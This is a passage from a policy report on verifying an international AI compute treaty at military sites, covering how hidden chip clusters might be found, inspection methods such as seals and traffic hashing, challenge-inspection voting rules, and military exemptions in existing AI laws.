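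Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on a shop or office.

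The direct test of these limits used a small sample. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program might also be able to find sites somewhat smaller than 10 megawatts.

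Those results also leave out false alarms, which matter a great deal in a wide search. If a program checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to investigate a thousand buildings that held no undeclared cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one piece of open research. They think it shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it does not establish the smallest site that searchers could find. Intelligence agencies may have better unpublished methods.

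Some large sites are exceptions too. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail than satellites, but they still show only the exterior and need access to the country's airspace.

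### Power records, network traffic and vibrations

Electricity companies' records can reveal a data centre because it draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Few enough customers draw 10 megawatts or more that investigators could check them all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Investigators would also have to consider smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 such mines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody had turned it into a data centre.

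Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres draw at least 1 megawatt, as do many cold stores and supermarkets. Millions of American businesses each use about as much power as a 100-kilowatt cluster.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is of limited use here because little of the heavy, regular traffic that distinguishes AI training leaves the cluster's internal network. An agency might learn more from payments, messages or recruitment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft treaty's lead author, suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring.

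Sensors can also pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibration from compressors and fans. They have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country. They are most useful for underground sites, which cameras cannot photograph.

### How many chips have no known owner?

Another way to search is to subtract the chips with known owners from the total that manufacturers have sold. A hidden cluster cannot be larger than the remainder, provided the sales count is complete and the known owners have hidden nothing.

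Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures:

20.2 million in total − 15.7 million traced to an owning company = 4.5 million

Of those 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller companies and unknowns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million untraced. The 20.2 million appears to be a count of H100-equivalents, although they call these figures numbers of chips.

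A limit of a million is very loose. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A secret site that large would need about a gigawatt of power, so satellites would probably reveal it even without a chip count. But the same million could supply ten clusters of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000. Investigators relying on counting alone would have to account for all but 0.05% of the world's stock to rule out even one hidden cluster of 10,000.

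Public estimates of who owns AI chips are far too imprecise to find a particular group of 10,000 chips. Epoch AI did not follow individual chips to produce its ownership estimates. Its *Methodology* explains that Nvidia reported earning about half its data-centre revenue from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI divided that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' spending, then converted it into chips. The method works fairly well for large companies, and according to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

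The remainder is especially uncertain. In April, Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated the "Other" category by around a million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026). That error was as large as the quantity Koopmanschap and Barten use to limit the size of a hidden cluster. The underlying sales figures also cover only five chip designers, and start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

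The larger problem in finding military clusters is that a chip with a known owner can still be in a secret place. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so Amazon's chips count as Amazon's even if they sit in a classified cloud region that serves the CIA. If a contractor owns a military cluster on paper, subtracting the 15.7 million would remove the chips that inspectors were looking for.

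### How many chips have a known location?

Locating chips would solve that problem, and public researchers have made quick progress. Koopmanschap and Barten use an early figure of 15% for the share of the world's AI computing power that had been located. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. The share rose to 26% by the end of March 2026. By September it was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The December estimate is only slightly higher, at 46%.

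Most of the other half is probably not secret. Epoch AI has concentrated on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. The 96 sites in the database average about 157 megawatts, nearly 16 times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult. Success with these sites is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would find a cluster of 10,000 chips.

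The database also gives a rough idea of how much the total has grown. Its sites have 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, which is about 15 million H100-equivalents at roughly 1,000 per megawatt. If those sites hold 46% of the total, the world now has around 33 million. Epoch AI gives a wide range for its coverage, so the true figure could be anywhere from 19 million to 50 million. On the middle estimate, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.03% of the world's stock.

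### What changes when the owner is an army

Satellites can photograph military bases without permission, and Scher points out that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START prohibited the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring. But a data centre may be harder to identify on a base than elsewhere. Its generators, substations and large cooling plants would stand out less, because many bases already have such equipment for hospitals, workshops and communications centres.

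Most of the other evidence depends on someone's cooperation. The armed forces can close the airspace. A base with its own power plant may leave little trace in a utility's records, and the US Army is asking developers to bring power plants to its bases for ordinary commercial reasons. A secret project may produce none of the press releases and public permits that Epoch AI relies on.

These gaps tend to occur together. On a classified base, the same secrecy rules can block utility records, permits and overflights at once, and searchers who had counted on all three might be left with only satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten rightly argue that combining independent methods improves the odds. If three methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time, but the odds are lower when the same rules can block several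 methods.

Domestic enforcement is also weaker, because the government would be checking on itself. Civilian investigators may lack the clearance to enter a classified site, and Scher and colleagues concede that sting operations probably would not work against a state's own violations. Partly to prevent lax self-policing, Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country had agreed to appoint. A defence ministry would probably object to these warrants as strongly as to a challenge inspection by foreigners.

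Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to foreign verifiers. For clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, the methods they rate highest depend on paperwork and people.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No | No | No |
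| Supply-chain tracking | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

The ratings are informed guesses, and Scher and colleagues report no tests to support them. The high ratings for supply-chain tracking depend heavily on whether secret programmes buy chips the way everyone else does.

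### Do classified programmes leave a paper trail?

According to Scher and colleagues, undeclared military programmes "will likely have sourced their chips through traceable channels at some point". Armies do not have their own chip factories, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. The chips in the government machines described earlier came from commercial suppliers, which supports Scher and colleagues' argument.

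Those examples come from programmes that did not hide their purchases, however, so they cannot show how often a secret programme leaves a trace. And a record that chips passed through "traceable channels at some point" may not show where they ended up. According to Epoch AI, chip makers often deliver to companies that assemble servers, which then sell to the final customer, so inspectors would need records from every seller in the chain. Scher and colleagues propose letting foreign inspectors spot-check limited samples of sales data. That could expose widespread false reporting, but might easily miss one shipment of a few hundred chips.

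Customs records can reveal a large flow of smuggled chips, but they do not show which buildings the chips went to. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It also warns that its estimate of chips smuggled into China, whose middle value is 660,000 H100-equivalents, is probably too low because much smuggling goes undetected.

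The claim by Scher and colleagues is therefore plausible if it means that records exist, but much weaker if it means that inspectors could follow those records to a particular base. Inspectors would have the best chance if the purchase was large and recent and the supplier's government cooperated.

### China's own chips

China's domestic production makes the supplier's cooperation harder to get. Huawei designs the Ascend, China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, and Scher and colleagues include it among the companies whose sales records inspectors should obtain. Epoch AI currently assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group, so its figures cannot distinguish chips in a Chinese internet company's data centre from chips in a PLA laboratory.

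American inspectors would have to trust records from a Chinese company such as Huawei, whose government might be hiding the purchases. China would have a similar problem with Nvidia and AMD, which are American, but it would have an outside check on Nvidia's total output because the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. A comparable check on Huawei's chips would probably require inspectors inside Chinese factories. They could count new chips, but not those made before they arrived.

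Chinese chips are no harder to detect physically, because they need power and cooling like any others. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre full of Ascend chips in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's. The case shows only that researchers can study large Chinese clusters from public evidence, because Huawei was not running this one as a secret military site.

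A hidden cluster might also be easier to notice in China than in the United States, because China's stock of chips is smaller, but only if outsiders knew how large that stock should be. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares applied to the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, a missing cluster of 100,000 would be about 5% of China's stock and 0.7% of America's.

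### People who know about the site

Whistleblowers could expose a cluster even if it were not visible from space. Scher and colleagues mention military facilities as places where foreign intelligence may fail and an insider could help. A data centre needs technicians, electricians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might report it. Scher and colleagues also think a state would sign such a treaty only if many people feared advanced AI, so some of the staff might share that fear.

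Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. They like whistleblower programmes because these are simple and need no new technology. But they say it is unclear how well any of the three layers would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

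The more people know about an undeclared site, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then about 87% with 200 people (1 − 0.99^200) and 18% with 20. A large site is therefore harder to keep secret, but a cluster of 100 chips might need only a few trusted staff. The real odds of a report from a military site could be much lower, because armed forces choose people for their discretion and can prosecute those who talk.

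Treaties and laws could protect and reward whistleblowers. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An American law of 1949 already allows up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, to settle in the country. But Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them. An army might find it more acceptable for its own country's leader to order people to report violations. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter, and Scher proposes that world leaders give similar instructions about secret AI projects. Such an order would help uncover a project run by a rogue unit, but not one that the leader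 had approved.

Even these sources may not be enough to find the smallest clusters. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers made around half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", and they also fall below the draft's 16-chip threshold. A military laboratory could still use one to develop better training methods, which would reduce the number of chips it needed in a larger cluster.

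## How could inspectors check a military cluster without learning its secrets?

Once inspectors know where a military cluster is, they need to find out how many AI chips it has and whether any are training a model above the treaty's limit. In principle, they could do this without reading classified files. But the checks that best protect secrets either stop the chips from working or restrict what they can do, and engineers are still developing the checks that would let a ministry use its chips freely.

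| What a ministry would want to hide | Would inspectors need to know it? |
|---|---|
| Data, such as intelligence reports | No, although some checks would have to process it |
| Models | Only how much computing went into training them |
| Targets and current operations | No |
| Computing capacity | Yes |
| Reliability, such as how often chips fail | No, but power and traffic records could reveal it |
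| Links to other sites | Partly, because linked sites could train one model together |

A ministry cannot expect to keep its computing capacity secret, because capacity is what the treaty limits. It has a better chance of protecting its other secrets. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, so that inspectors who visit the chips see less. An army could do that with a new data centre, but not with a computer room inside an existing headquarters.

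### Switching the chips off

The least intrusive check is to seal the chips and make sure they stay off. Inspectors would count the cabinets, watch the owner cut the power, and put seals on the doors and switches. They would learn how many chips there were but nothing about what the chips had been used for. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

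The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already does similar work on a large scale, with 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Scher and colleagues. But seals alone would not stop a capable state from tampering. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware fully tamper-proof, so he assumes that cameras, sensors or guards would watch the equipment.

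Inspectors might also want to check that the owner did not switch off a cluster partway through a banned training run. They could fill its memory with random data and ask for pieces of that data at unpredictable moments. If the right pieces came back fast enough, the machine would have no room left for a half-trained model. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. Experiments are at an early stage. Even if the method works, the owner could keep a copy of the model somewhere else.

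Sealing would suit spare chips or a cluster awaiting a better inspection method, but not chips that a ministry needs every day.

### Measuring from the perimeter

Inspectors can also measure what crosses a site's boundary. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stood outside former missile plants. They could not enter the plants, but they could weigh large departing vehicles and x-ray some of them. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they also had a neutron detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside.

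At a data centre, inspectors could measure electricity use and network traffic. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, but limit it much more if inspectors can also re-run the declared work. Power readings protect secrets fairly well, though. Their coarseness can be an advantage when the main worry is leaks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers.

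Network traffic contains far more information, so the difficulty is to record it without letting inspectors read it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would calculate a short fingerprint of the passing data, called a hash. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the hash.

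Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the owner to produce the matching data in a secure room. A simple glass splitter would send the owner a copy of everything that went to the inspectors, so the owner could confirm that nothing else was leaving. If the owner had misreported a fraction p of the records, the chance of catching at least one in k random checks would be:

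1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The design fits a military cluster less well than a commercial one. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for data centres that serve outside customers. Their device makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but an army could train a model and use it inside the same building. The owner would also have to store the original traffic for as long as inspectors might ask for it, and a security officer would probably object to keeping an archive of classified messages.

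### Restricting the links between chips

Slow links between chips prevent large training runs, but they would also cripple the weapons simulations described earlier. They could work well for a headquarters that only runs finished models, and inspectors could check the links without seeing any code. Suppose the headquarters has 1,000 H100s in groups of eight, with only slow connections between the groups. At the rate used earlier, each group would need about four years for a banned run of 10^24 FLOP. It would need about five months to reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's lower limit for further training of an existing model.

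Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 500 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers (500 gigabytes) but not as 16-bit numbers. Bigger models would need bigger groups of chips, which could also train faster. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody rewired the hall after they left. Scher and colleagues also base the method on the algorithms of 2025, and better ways of training over slow links would weaken it.

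### Devices on or beside the chips

A ministry that wants both fast links and freedom to train smaller models would have to accept closer monitoring. Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement of which software they are running. The FAR.AI report points out that anyone relying on the statement has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and that these features give limited protection against an expert with physical access. A military has full physical access to the chips on its own base. China would also have little reason to trust a statement from an American chip on an American base.

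Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, and such a change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and he says they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

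A separate device beside the chip would be easier to add to existing hardware than a built-in one. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both kinds until research makes substantial progress. They also designed their methods for jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. A ministry with a few hundred chips could therefore exceed that limit without running a job of the size these methods are meant to catch.

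### Re-running samples of the work

Re-running would let a ministry use its chips for almost any permitted purpose, but it brings inspectors closest to the secrets. Cankaya proposes an audit room inside the owner's own site, with no outside connection except tightly controlled links for inspectors' requests and results:

1. Inspectors choose some hashes at random.
2. The owner brings the matching data into the room.
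3. Three small clusters repeat the work. The owner trusts one of them, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. If the results agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see the same copy.

Each side relies on its own computers, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The whole arrangement might fit in three server racks.

The method depends on getting exactly the same answer twice. AI chips can give slightly different results when they add numbers in a different order, and a cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that software can reproduce a model's answers bit for bit, even on a different type of Nvidia chip. That result covers inference, but the treaty would limit training, and the workshop's participants listed evidence about training as a direction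 for future research.

A defence ministry would probably object most to the inspectors' cluster, because a rival's computer would be processing classified data. The computer could leak information through the timing of its answers or through deliberate false disagreements, each of which can convey one bit. Cankaya proposes randomising the timing and limiting how many disagreements are allowed before an investigation starts. But faults can also cause disagreements, and he acknowledges that the two sides would need an agreed way to tell a fault from cheating.

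An alternative is a jointly trusted data centre, perhaps on neutral ground as Harack and colleagues suggest, but the ministry's data would then have to leave the base.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the audit room. They prove mathematically that a computation happened as declared, without revealing the data behind it. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself. According to the FAR.AI report, researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years, and it is becoming plausible that leading models will have real-time proofs in the coming years.

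### How soon could these methods be ready?

| Method | Published estimate |
|---|---|
| Seals, cameras and guards | In use at nuclear sites now |
| Limits on links | Minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Device that hashes network traffic | A few months for a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Secure device added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
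| Mechanisms built into chips | Months for weaker versions, two to five years for ones that resist a state cheating in secret (Scher and colleagues, citing earlier work) |
| A full system for data centres | About five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

These are researchers' judgements, and a working demonstration would need much more work before a defence ministry allowed it into a classified hall. In 2025 Scher and colleagues kept the range of two to five years from a report more than a year old, because they knew of no significant progress since. The May 2026 FAR.AI report says many of the approaches are not yet ready to deploy at scale.

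Some simpler checks could come sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place in about a year for verifying where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. The paper is mainly about enforcing American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

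### What earlier inspectors achieved

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the main model for managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

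Managed access would work well for counting chips. Suppose a ministry had 200 cabinets, covered every screen and label, and let inspectors open any 20. If ten cabinets held undeclared chips, the inspectors would have about a 66% chance of opening at least one. Managed access would work less well for finding out what the chips had been doing, because an owner can delete a model and leave nothing for a visitor to see, whereas a nerve agent can leave traces on pipes and walls.

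The convention shows that states with secret military sites will agree to managed access in a treaty. It provides little evidence of how managed access works in a real dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The United States protected its secrets more bluntly in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, which took effect in 2009 and gave the agency more information about American nuclear work and more access to it. The protocol excludes "activities with direct national security significance" and the places and information connected with them. The United States alone decides what qualifies. This exclusion made the protocol acceptable to the US government, which could then tell other countries that it had accepted the inspections it wanted from them.

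This exclusion works for the IAEA because the United States may legally have nuclear weapons, so inspectors do not need to show that its military programme is free of them. Under a chip treaty that banned large training runs everywhere, the same exclusion could hide a banned run.

The Trilateral Initiative came closer to what a chip treaty would need. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing its shape or exact composition. A detector would measure the radiation from a closed container, but the full readings could reveal how the weapon worked, so the engineers put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. A computer behind the barrier compared the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the inspector saw only a green or red light.

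The project produced prototypes and draft legal terms, but the governments never put the system into use. The hardest problem was assuring the host that the box did not leak secrets, and assuring the inspector that the host had not rigged it to show green. Cankaya's audit room has the same problem with a much harder measurement. A fairly simple instrument can check the radiation from plutonium, but recognising a training run means interpreting code and data.

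### Who could block a challenge inspection?

All these methods require inspectors to have access to the site. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows up to 20 such visits a year in each country. If one of 200 equally suspicious buildings held a hidden cluster, 20 visits would give inspectors a 10% chance of finding it that year.

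The 24 hours begin only when the Executive Council calls for the inspection. The council decides by consensus, so either of its first two members, the United States and China, could block a visit to its own bases or an ally's. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, but the draft does not specify whether a country could reject an inspector after learning of a visit.

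Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their voting rule is nearly the reverse of the convention's. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the country requesting the inspection nor the one facing it may take part in the decision. The convention's process is also slower, because the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site's perimeter.

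| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| If the council cannot agree | No inspection | Inspection goes ahead |
| Can the inspected country block it alone? | Yes, if it sits on the council | No |

If a council of only the United States and China copied the convention's rule, neither country could vote on a US request to visit a Chinese base, so nobody could stop the inspection. Either country could then demand entry to the other's most secret sites up to 20 times a year. A larger council would make the rule more workable, because members outside the dispute could reject an abusive request.

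Even after a veto, the draft allows a country with credible evidence of a violation to turn to sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes. The council reviews such actions only afterwards. This makes a blocked inspection more dangerous, because it removes a peaceful way to settle the suspicion. Baker and colleagues mention that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. That would discourage vetoes, but it would also count against an honest ministry that was protecting a real secret.

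### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. A government that worries about what a rival could infer from monitoring data provides less of it, which leaves the rival less certain that the government is complying. Better AI can extract more evidence from the remaining data, but also more secrets, so the government becomes more guarded. Domestic opponents of the agreement then point to the remaining doubt and demand stronger proof, which requires more access.

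Even routine records could reveal secrets. Daley suggests that patterns of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is, and that a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn by using future AI to analyze stored records.

Daley's evidence for this loop comes from nuclear history rather than AI agreements. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. The two countries' numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and the draft's limit of 20 visits is a similar judgement. The loop seems most likely with methods that collect detailed records. A seal or a slow cable can give inspectors more assurance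 without giving them more data.

Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that inspectors should be able to get the answer about compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He writes that it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of large AI clusters can achieve this against a state. He mentions research that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but does not think it shows that a whole treaty system could do the same.

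By that standard, sealing and link limits do well, because inspectors learn little beyond the number of chips and their wiring. The network device nearly meets it in theory, since the owner sees a copy of everything that leaves, although inspectors could still infer from the number of hashes when the cluster was busy. A detailed power log does badly, but a meter that reported only whether monthly use had passed an agreed level would do better, much like the green and red lights used in the Trilateral Initiative.

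The draft treaty does not meet Daley's standard. It requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. Each country's intelligence service could therefore study the other's monitoring records for as long as it liked. To meet the standard, a treaty would have to drop that second rule or greatly reduce what is collected.

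Daley also wants evidence to arrive in time for other countries to act. Under the draft's limits, checking samples weeks later would be too late, because a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a banned run in 2.8 hours. He recommends that rival countries start testing methods together before they negotiate, to find out what each method detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI.

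## What do exemptions in today's AI laws suggest a treaty would leave out?

Inspection methods help only at sites that a treaty covers, and governments have kept their armed forces out of almost every general AI law so far. A treaty that copied those laws would exempt computing used for military or national security purposes, including computing that companies own. But most of the laws are a weak guide to a treaty, because they mainly protect consumers and citizens, and several could not have covered the armed forces.

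Only one of the texts below covered clusters of chips, and it is no longer in force. The others cover AI systems, models or services. To compare them, suppose a company trains one model and sells it to both hospitals and an army.

| Text | What decides whether it applies | The model sold to hospitals and an army |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Purpose | Company must comply, but the army's use is exempt |
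| Council of Europe convention | Purpose | Hospital use covered, army use not |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Purpose, as designated by decree | Probably covered, at least for the hospitals |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Size of the model and its developer | Company must comply if it is large enough |
| China's generative AI rules | Whether the service is open to the public | Covered only if the public can use it |
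| US cluster rule of 2023 (revoked) | Size of the cluster | Company must report the cluster if it is large enough |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI | Civilian or military field | Can discuss the hospitals' use only |

### Exemptions by purpose

Article 2(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes any AI system sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who does so. The exemption covers both an army and a company that builds a targeting system for it.

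Recital 24, an explanatory note in the Act, covers systems with more than one use. A company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but an army's use of that system is exempt. An army's use of a system made for civilians is also exempt. A military system comes under the Act when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, such as when the police borrow it to look for a suspect.

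The same approach would work badly for chips. A data centre that served both hospitals and an army would have to register, but inspectors could check only the hospitals' computing jobs, and the operator could keep changing which chips ran them.

The Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if they put those models on the European market. A defence ministry that trained such a model for its own use would not have to notify the Commission.

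The exemption widened as the Act went through the legislature. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for military purposes, and the final text adds defence and national security. ECNL (2022), a European civil-society group, complained that an intermediate draft did not make clear whether the exemption covered systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell to ministries, or work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping and conflict prevention. The final wording covers those systems and is much more likely than the draft to cover non-lethal work.

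In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, but left the military exemption as it was.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its 2024 convention on AI has three exclusions, and all of them would matter in a chip treaty:

- A state need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to" protecting its national security. This is looser than the EU's "exclusively", so a state could more easily claim the exemption for a system that also had civilian uses.
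- National defence falls outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A chip treaty that copied this would exempt most training, which is the activity it is supposed to check.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption that applies whatever type of organisation does the work. "Blanket" is a little too strong, because states accept the exclusion on the understanding that their exempt activities still comply with human rights law and respect democratic institutions (European Commission, 2025). But a state that does not apply the convention to its intelligence agencies need not submit them to the convention's oversight. A similar promise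 in a chip treaty to keep secret clusters within the training limit would give a rival very little assurance.

The negotiators could have followed the approach of existing human rights treaties. ECNL (2023) argued that treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights accept national security as a reason for restricting rights only if the law clearly provides for the restriction and it is necessary and proportionate. A government then has to justify each restriction and cannot remove a whole field from the treaty. Managed access is similar because the site is covered and the host has to account for what it withholds.

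South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4(2) exempts AI that is solely for defence or national security, and a presidential decree designates which systems qualify. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the Act otherwise covers government agencies when they develop, provide or use AI in a business-related context, so the exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its owner. The science ministry can inspect the premises of businesses it suspects of breaking certain rules and demand their data, but exempt systems escape this scrutiny.

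English summaries of Article 4(2) differ in a way that affects dual-use systems. The Future of Privacy Forum says the exemption covers systems developed *and* deployed exclusively for defence or security, while NYCU, a university in Taiwan, says it covers systems developed *or* used solely for those purposes. A commercial model that an army adopted would stay under the Act on the first reading, but the army's copy could be exempt on the second.

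Treaty drafters might borrow the Korean requirement that someone designate the exempt systems in advance. A treaty could require each state to list the kinds of cluster it wanted to exempt, so that other states could object before signing.

### Laws that needed no military exemption

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no general exemption for AI used by armed forces. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework even if the Pentagon is a customer, although it may redact details to protect national security. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

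New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted universities doing academic research, an exemption based on the owner, but had no such exemption for armed forces.

The US Constitution bars states from directly regulating the federal government, so neither state could have regulated the Pentagon's own clusters. Their laws are therefore almost no evidence of what American defence officials would accept.

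China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover the PLA, or companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public. A company with a public chatbot would have to follow the rules for the chatbot, but not for a copy of the same model installed on an army's servers.

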